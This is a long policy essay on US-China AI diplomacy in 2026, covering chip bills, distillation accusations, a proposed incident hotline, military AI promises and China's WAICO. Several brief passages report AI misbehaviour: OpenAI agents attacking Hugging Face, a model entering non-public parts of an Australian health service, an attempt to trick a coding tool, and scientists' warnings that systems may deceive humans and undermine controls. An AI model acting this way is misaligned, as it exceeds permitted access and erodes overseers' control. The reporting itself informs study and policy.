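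The ban on Blackwell sales would change little in practice, because the administration already refuses to license anything better than the H200. But the president can reverse his own policy at a summit, and he could not waive a statute so easily. This is the ban's main attraction for anyone who fears that Trump will trade chips for soybeans or for promises about AI. The ban would also prevent the United States from using Blackwell sales, its most valuable source of leverage, in negotiations until at least the middle of 2028, whatever China offered on safety.

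The bills gained support more because of a scandal at Nvidia than because of any judgement about Chinese AI safety. The Business Times reported that fresh criticism from both parties of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pushed lawmakers to back the package. At a hearing in early December, senators questioned Huang about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, took part in smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

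### The distillation accusations

On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models. The agencies made the accusations in a cybersecurity advisory, which contains no criminal charges and imposes no penalty, although news reports sometimes call the accusations charges. At least three of the six companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, had signed the AI Safety Commitments in 2024.

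In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, but object to the scale and method of its use by six China-based companies. They allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. The agencies consider this the core of the companies' strategy and think it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

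Some of the advisory's details are specific. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that British and American testers examined in July. MiniMax is said to have tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. But the advisory is careless about DeepSeek, which it says copied a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but the advisory's account cannot be right as written.

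The American companies had made similar claims before. Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. The White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo. Lawfare's columnists did not expect the government's plan to worry China's laboratories much. The companies' claims are plausible because several of them independently reported the same pattern, but all of them compete with the firms they accuse.

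China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but did not directly deny the conduct. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as common practice, noted that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It did not address the difference between training on a model that its developer has published openly and using fake accounts to get round a ban.

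The accusations count against the argument that the United States can rely on its lead. If Chinese companies can copy American models this cheaply, each American advance helps them catch up, and according to the advisory, distillation makes their development much faster. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

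The agencies advise American companies to watch for heavy use by new accounts and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could hinder safety research, because a Chinese group that tests American models for dangerous abilities also sends many unusual requests and might receive altered answers without knowing it.

### Whether pressure spoils the talks

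Critics of these measures reply that each one helps convince Beijing that AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Chinese officials already suspected this in Geneva in 2024, and the commerce ministry repeated the charge in its statement, calling the advisory further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power.

The November rule gives them another argument, because its stated reasons include the danger that China could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Bessent wants the AI Dialogue to cover the same dangers, though mainly from terrorists and criminals. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the US will use whatever they concede about the dangers of China's models to justify its next restrictions. That would discourage the frank discussion of failed tests that Sheehan and others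 hope for.

Defenders of pressure answer that China kept talking after every measure. The sequence in 2026 bears them out on the dates:

| US measure | Immediate effect on Chinese companies | Next contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo on distillation, April | None | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold talks, about three weeks later |
| Chip bills join the defence bill, mid-July | None until they become law | New York talks, 20 September |
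| Distillation advisory, 8 September | None directly; advice to American companies | New York talks, twelve days later |
| Remote-access rule, filed 16 November | Data centres abroad need licences to supply them on a large scale | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, three days later |

The middle column shows that three of the four measures were accusations or proposals, so little of this was a real test. On 9 September the commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation, but said in the same statement that it was still willing to hold the dialogue. Washington did not act on the advisory before the talks, so the threat went untested. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) had warned that the accusations might complicate the leaders' meeting later that month. The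 accusations evidently did not prevent an agreement on the incident channel, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether China would have agreed to more without them.

Only the November rule restricted Chinese companies at once, and there is less evidence from that month. Xi met Trump on the day the rule took effect and called for more coordination on AI risks. But the two leaders also had trade business to settle, and the AI Dialogue may not have met that month. Their meeting therefore shows that a new chip rule did not wreck the wider relationship, but not that it left technical talks on AI unharmed. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the next day, analysts named the new curbs among the things that would test the détente.

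The dates also don't show that pressure made China agree to talks. Beijing had agreed to the dialogue in May, and by July officials were already planning a September meeting. The timing of the November rule probably had more to do with Washington than with Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster placed the rule in the context of worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would scrutinise the administration's record.

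China has broken off talks over political disputes before, as in 2022, so its decision to continue them in 2026 suggests that Beijing currently values the relationship, and perhaps the AI Dialogue, more than it resents these particular measures. A better test will come in early 2027, when the grace period for data centres ends and the ban on Blackwell sales may be law. If Chinese officials then bring technical experts and discuss testing in detail, pressure and talks can coexist, but the critics will have a stronger case if the officials talk about chips, as they did in Geneva.

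Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. This, she said, makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Divisions in the administration and in both parties

The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened chip restrictions. In 2025 the White House backed a lobbying effort led by Nvidia to remove an earlier set of restrictions, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. It relaxed the H200 policy in January 2026 and tightened the rules on rented computing power in November. The Commerce Department issued the November rule but, unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security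 Council wrote it and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent had openly described differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though after Shenzhen he played them down and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

Bessent's department is therefore responsible for both the AI Dialogue and the year's toughest restriction. He evidently thinks they are compatible. He proposed that the two countries exchange practices for testing models on 10 November, six days before the rule was released, when the Treasury was presumably working on it.

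In Congress, talks with China and chip restrictions are separate questions, and opinion on neither follows party lines. Among Republicans, James Lankford supports talks, while John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has concentrated on restrictions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026), issued the day before the Shenzhen meeting, he urges Congress to pass the export control bills. Two days later, he and another committee chairman released an investigation whose title summarizes its charge, the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such dependence would weaken an American lead even if American models stayed better, because companies using Chinese models would be exposed to any flaws in them.

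Some conservatives oppose the chip provisions to protect the same lead. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, argues that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry, and should leave such provisions out of the defence bill. People who make this argument usually say that sales to China pay for American research and keep Chinese customers from switching to Chinese chips. Bessent's remark about the lack of orders suggests that many of those customers are switching anyway.

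Democrats are just as divided about talks. Blumenthal opposes them, while Andy Kim is open to them. On 18 September, two days before the New York meeting, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led a group of 26 in calling for AI diplomacy with China, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants the AI dialogue with China to continue in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. His argument rests on the two countries' shared exposure to AI risks, not on trust. He said the Chinese Communist Party does not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems and their water authorities" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A member of Congress can accept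 this argument and still vote for every chip restriction in the defence bill.

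## Whether the two countries could check each other's promises

None of the published AI agreements between the United States and China lets either country inspect the other's systems. Each government has to rely on what the other publishes, what its own testers find and what its intelligence agencies learn. The table starts with the promises that are easiest to check. Neither government has promised to limit training, but the table includes such limits because any agreed slowdown would need them.

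| Promise | Made by | What would reveal a breach | Who could find it | What checking would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety policies | Companies | A missing document, or a release that ignores it | Any reader; staff, for breaches inside the company | Very little |
| Test models for severe risks | Companies | A model that gives help its developer says it refuses | Any good laboratory if the weights are public; otherwise only testers with access | Test methods and safeguards |
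| Warn of serious AI incidents | Both governments | An accident that a government knew about and kept quiet | Victims, security companies, journalists, spies | Security flaws and the abilities of unreleased models |
| Limit training | Nobody yet | More chips or computing time than a country declared | Inspectors in data centres | How developers build their models |
| Involve humans in major military decisions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | An order or record showing that a machine acted alone | Insiders and spies | Weapons software and command procedures |

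Outsiders can read a company's safety policy, but only its staff know whether managers follow it when a launch is at stake. Outsiders can check test results more easily, at least for open models. This favours the United States, because Chinese testers can reach the strongest American models only through the developer's own service, if at all. An agreement on testing would therefore require much more trust from China than from the United States, and Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for access to American models in return.

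Training is harder to monitor. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) contrasts AI models with nuclear warheads in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary for the Chinese website Huxiu. Inspectors and satellites can count warheads one by one, but AI companies can refuse to show their models and code by citing commercial secrecy, and no third party has the right to audit them.

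A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that the building is difficult to hide. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving customers. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, and those records could reveal the developer's methods. They would also need a reliable count of each country's chips, which is hard to get for China because of smuggling and overseas rental. Monitoring devices attached to the chips could in principle report the size of a run without copying the model, though each country would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them. None of the promises made so far requires such inspections, but Wagman's plan for an agreed slowdown probably would.

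### What the incident channel still lacks

Each government's list of results from September has one sentence on the incident channel. The Americans had deliberately kept the proposal narrow. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), chip export controls stayed out of the New York talks, so China could not easily make its agreement depend on them.

Accounts differ on whether the channel is running. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme from early October, that he understood it was. But Bessent, who is in a better position to know, implied in a speech on 10 November that it was not. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents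 were serious enough to report or what should happen after a warning.

Before the governments agreed on the channel, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had suggested who could run it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, proposes that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from CAISI. The department already hosts the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear risks, and CAISI has agreements with the main American laboratories to test models before release. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, or the regulator could lead, so that warnings reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy. However, the actual channel came out of trade talks, and neither government has announced that it will hand it to technical agencies.

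Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They would exclude slowly developing problems and attacks that are clearly the work of a state. The American proposal instead covers incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

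It is not clear that either threshold would have covered OpenAI's two best-known accidents of 2026. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face alarmed both governments but did not obviously endanger anyone's life. In June, during an internal exercise, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records, and it apologised publicly on 28 September. Chinese officials might well want to hear about such a case, because a model could enter one of their government's systems next.

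A low threshold would create a different problem, because officials who passed on hundreds of minor failures might miss the important one. Wang cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 cases of AI slipping out of control by 9 August, most of which did no real damage. But if officials waited for a catastrophe, they would have no practice in using the channel, so Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise think Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. Their analysis, *Before the first AI crisis*, was published for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, as the September summit ended.

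The governments also have to decide who judges whether an incident is serious. The agreed text does not specify whether each government judges for itself or they judge together. Wang thinks Beijing worries that a definition written by Washington alone could turn the channel into a way of pressuring China.

According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a Chinese state-media account, people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been too short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The post lists what remains open:

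- which incidents a government must report;
- how soon it must report them;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to report.

Yuyuan Tantian wants binding requirements on all four, while Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. A voluntary channel would be easier to set up, and a penalty for silence would do little good unless the other country could prove an accident had happened. But a government that stays silent doesn't break a voluntary promise, so an outsider could learn only that the channel had been useless that time.

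Even an honest government cannot report an accident it doesn't know about. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report incidents to their own government. They still advise starting on the channel now, because it will take time to build.

What a government should do after receiving a warning is also undefined. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and shares Xiao's fear that one country could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Elmgren and Koh would use a standard form for messages and limit them to technical facts, without blame or intelligence. To help the other country defend itself, however, the sender may still have to reveal an unrepaired security flaw or a model's ability that no one outside the laboratory has seen.

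The US government may also resist detailed joint procedures. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue in September but said it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Abiri wants the two governments to move on to what developers must do before release, because a warning comes only after something has gone wrong.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

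The usual argument for a hotline comes from the Cold War. Before the Washington-Moscow line opened in August 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by handing them to a telegraph company's messenger. According to Lawfare, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that the embassy could only pray the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments used the hotline dozens of times, including during the Six-Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence policy.

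The American and Chinese record is much worse. In April 1998 the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate defence line went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and failed during the balloon incident of 2023. Setting up a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, which is too slow for responding to an AI agent that can break into a network in minutes or hours.

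Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run the AI channel, because military contacts suffer most in a political dispute. That would help, but the presidential link, which was not military, also failed. The subject of the call may matter more than who answers it. In all four episodes, Beijing was in dispute with Washington over something one of them had done, and answering could have looked like a concession. If the United States called to warn of an accident at an American laboratory, Chinese officials would only have to listen. The channel is therefore most likely to work when a government reports its own mistake and least likely when it demands an explanation.

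Each country could check only part of a promise to staff a hotline and report accidents over it. Regular test calls would easily show whether the line was staffed. But if no reports came, neither country could tell whether the other had no accidents to report or had chosen not to report them.

### The Chinese cargo ship

Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a confrontation between the American military and a Chinese ship. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with the help of AI wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The military "swung into action with plans to intercept the vessel", according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN cited four anonymous sources, according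 to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's report, adds that American aircraft had taken off and troops were ready to board when a review of the intelligence exposed the false claim about the cargo, which a chatbot had produced. CNN's sources also said that American agencies use different AI models without a common standard of reliability. Wang writes that the Pentagon declined to comment and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the situation. The story therefore rests on four anonymous sources familiar with the event, which is better evidence than a single source would be.

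Neither government has connected the case to the incident channel. Wang points out that the dates are close: CNN's report came on 18 September, the talks on 20 September and China's list of results on 26 September. A summary printed above his article calls the near miss the direct cause of the agreement. The timing doesn't support that, because officials were already planning the September talks by July. The near miss may have given American officials a private reason to want a hotline, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

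The channel might not have helped much in any case. Until the review, American officers didn't know they had an AI incident to report, because they thought they had found a smuggler. If they had asked Beijing about the cargo, a denial would have been of little use, since China would have denied their suspicion whether or not it was correct. The channel would have been more useful if troops had boarded the ship, because American officials could then have explained that a false report had misled them before Chinese commanders decided how to respond.

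### A promise about humans in war

The ship case also bears on the promise that Bessent says Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen, that humans will take part in major military decisions. An analyst wrote the report and officers planned the operation, yet they nearly boarded the wrong ship because they trusted a machine's output. A human also caught the error. Involving people is worthwhile, but it protects against a bad decision only if someone has the time and authority to question the output.

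In the published accounts, the promise doesn't require much. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. China could also deny having made it, since Xinhua's readout omits it.

Even if the two countries agreed on a text, inspecting the software would prove little about whether either was complying. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks by itself may run the same program with one setting different, and a technician could switch that setting after the inspectors left. A thorough inspection would also show a rival how the weapon recognises its targets, and so how to fool it.

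The chain of command is no easier to inspect. Officers approve attacks in secret headquarters, under procedures that would be useful to an enemy. A record with an officer's name on it proves that someone pressed a button, but not that the officer read the evidence or had more than a few seconds to refuse. Firm evidence of a breach would probably come from a defector, an intercepted order or a captured weapon that needed no link to an operator, and much of it would turn up only after fighting had begun.

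Public military policy gives an earlier but weaker indication. The state television programme reported that at the start of 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make American forces "AI-first" and to adopt AI faster in training, intelligence and combat. The strategy doesn't break the promise, because a force can use AI widely and still leave the decision to attack to a person. But faster operations give that person less time to think, and China's army has the same incentive to speed up.

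Some people still see value in commitments that nobody can inspect. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was worth having even though it included no inspections. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential, and that it would be "deeply irresponsible" to race ahead without discussing the risks. On this view, a general promise is useful because it gives officials a reason to meet and can be made more precise later.

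A shared interest in keeping a promise can also partly replace inspection. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI, told the same programme that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. Similarly, no president or general wants a machine to start a war without orders, so each country has reason to keep control of that decision regardless of what the other does. The argument is much weaker for air defence or drone swarms, where waiting for a human could mean losing the battle. The promise is therefore most believable if it covers only the start of a major operation, which is the narrowest of Bessent's three versions.

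Believing the promise also carries a risk, because a government convinced that humans order every major attack would be more likely to treat one caused by a malfunction as deliberate. Its rival would then need a working incident channel to explain what had happened, and someone on the other side willing to answer.

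## How other governments have received China's proposals

China directs most of its AI diplomacy at countries other than the United States, and developing countries have been the most welcoming. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed up as founding members of China's new AI organisation, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no G7 member. Western governments have dealt with China on AI mainly at summits and through scientists. China mainly offers its new partners training, cheap models and a say in the rules, so few of them have had to judge whether its safety promises are sincere.

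### The action plan and the UN

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Most of its 13 points concern innovation, infrastructure, data and help for developing countries, and only one is mainly about safety.

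The safety proposals are still fairly concrete. Concordia AI highlighted shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise, a global framework for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. But China issued the plan in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no ministry is publicly responsible for carrying it out. When ministers from more than 30 countries and international organisations met at the conference, the official summary gave much more attention to closing the gap in access to AI than to risk.

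The plan makes the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). This suits China because every country has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are the majority there. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The United States supported it, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a few months earlier. China and Zambia also lead a group on the same subject, made up of 80 countries and UN bodies by Basu's count.

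That consensus has since broken down. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which China's plan had supported. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, and Semafor's *Token diplomacy* noted that the leaders of the top American laboratories stayed away.

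Neither UN body can make binding rules, and no AI treaty is under discussion at the UN, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The panel can only publish findings, and the United States voted against it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories were China, 12 other Asian countries, 10 African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries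 signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

WAICO needs three ratifications before it legally exists. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. At that point WAICO still needed two more.

Magliveras's analysis of the agreement describes an organisation with few powers. A Council of all members, supported by a Secretariat, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The Council could agree principles and guidelines, but the provisions he describes include no inspections or penalties. Any state may apply to join without meeting any standard on AI safety.

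No budget figure is public. WAICO's Council will set each member's yearly contribution on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, with ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the poorest countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. The Chinese government or Chinese AI companies could therefore pay for much of WAICO's work, though the agreement forbids gifts that would distort the organization's purposes.

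Severe risks are a small part of WAICO's programme. One of its four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The other three concern development, cooperation and access. Risk does not appear in its six functions, which are closer to a work plan. They include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and building an open-source ecosystem. The standards work could include tests for dangerous abilities if members wanted. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so it will not deal with autonomous weapons.

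Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the ratification and said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, Xinhua reported. He did not mention loss of control or weapons, although Xi had warned of loss of control in Shanghai the day after the signing. The open-source work could even make severe risks harder to manage, because many countries that would receive open models have little capacity to defend against cyberattacks.

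### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

In 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

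Britain limited which sessions China could attend at its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, took part on the first day and told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. On the second day, Britain met without China to discuss government testing of new models with a smaller group of like-minded countries and companies.

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. This is much closer to what Western researchers mean by severe risks than anything in WAICO's list of purposes. A Western host got China to sign stronger language on severe risks than China later wrote into its own organisation's founding agreement.

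Truss's concern about state control had some basis, since Chinese regulators test models mainly for political content. But her objection to the invitation was weaker because Sunak's two-day format kept China from getting access to sensitive testing methods.

### The European Union and Singapore

The EU has not joined WAICO, and Magliveras doubts it ever will, because it already has a binding AI law. Europe has moved closer to Washington on supply chains. In June 2026 Germany and the EU signed on to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). France had at first opposed EU participation, a disagreement that Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) described as a sign of Europe's fragmentation. Japan and South Korea had joined earlier. Brookings saw their membership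 as evidence that middle powers still default to a US-led framework when they haven't built their own, even as their trust in the United States falls.

Europe joined Pax Silica without committing to the American view of regulation. The EU still has much stricter rules on AI companies than the United States does, and France went on to organise the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. European governments have kept their distance from China's organisation, but they have not agreed with Washington that the world needs no common rules.

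Singapore talks to both the United States and China more easily than most governments do. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American companies and universities and from Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. Singapore also belongs to the network of government safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024, which China has never joined.

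Singapore's neutrality has limits. It signed the Pax Silica declaration and did not join WAICO, although most of its neighbours in South-East Asia did. It is also subject to the November US rule against chip diversion. Singapore is therefore better placed to host scientists than to mediate between the United States and China, which in any case now have their own dialogue.

### Why access matters more to developing countries

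Countries without a leading AI laboratory can do little about how companies train frontier models, and their more immediate worry is whether they will be able to use them. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion matters more to them than Washington realises. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* (2026) similarly found that the offer of training and regional centres suited their complaints well.

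American policy has strengthened China's case. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, which gave countries that relied on closed American models reason to fear losing them. An open Chinese model, once downloaded, keeps working whatever Beijing later decides. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

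In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively but had not endorsed China's wider vision or its proposed institutions. He argued that many of them also see value in human rights safeguards. Two months later, 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, so his point about institutions is out of date. He may still be right that developing countries don't endorse China's wider vision, because joining a body that offers training requires very little of a government. Basu also warned that, wherever people use them, Chinese models might censor subjects such as the right to protest.

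Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, saw WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to build on Chinese technology. She noted that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had not been very successful. She found this offer more attractive, but would not be convinced until a broader range of countries joined. More countries have since joined, from a somewhat wider range of regions, but none of them is a rich democracy.

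The United States has considered making countries choose between American and Chinese AI coalitions. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both (TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world’s AI alliances* (2026)). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft says, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story. Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first, and Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, stressed that the draft was not a binding decision.

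An ultimatum might keep some countries out of WAICO. It could also persuade governments, particularly those that depend on both countries for technology, of China's claim that the United States treats AI as a way to control others. The draft's quoted objection is to overlapping memberships and conflicting expectations, not to anything China has done about safety.

### What scientists have agreed

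Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than their governments on severe risks. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its dangers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise him. Andrew Yao, now a leading figure in CnAISDA, was among the senior advisers to the first full edition in January 2025. China backed the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States did not, for reasons that are unclear.

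The report describes evidence and leaves policy to governments, so supporting it commits China to little. But Chinese experts helped shape its account of loss of control and biological misuse, which makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss these risks as an American invention.

Another group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held its fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned in a statement that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that the group had mostly placed such dangers in the future in earlier statements, but now said that some current systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. The group asked developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe and governments to agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders could verify.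 The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Fu Ying, the State Council adviser Xue Lan and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

All of them signed as individuals. But Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and a vice minister of science. The official accounts mention safety only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Hinton's warnings about loss of control made any difference. The same week, Chinese companies' voluntary safety pledge was expanded to include a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and share best practices. By then, five more companies had joined the original 17.

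In *DigiChina*'s forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argued that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China can't claim global leadership without engaging with other countries' concerns about safety. She was unsure whether China would act on its words.

### Who signed what

The signatures do not show one country consistently supporting international AI agreements and the other consistently refusing them. The table covers the main non-binding texts from the AI summits and the separate summits on military AI.

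| Text | United States | China | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | The US promoted its own principles for responsible use; China opposed seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI and wanted the UN involved |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | The US wanted to address the full range of AI risks; China stressed equal rights to AI |
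| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | China said only that it remained open and constructive |
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | The US warned against excessive regulation; China said it wanted to cooperate on development and security |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No official reason known from either |
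| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | No detailed reason known from either; the text was voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | No official reason known from either |

According to Basu, Vice President JD Vance made clear at the Paris summit that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety got in the way. Britain also refused to sign the summit's statement, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The statement was mostly about inclusion and sustainability, so China's signature is little evidence of how concerned China is about severe risks.

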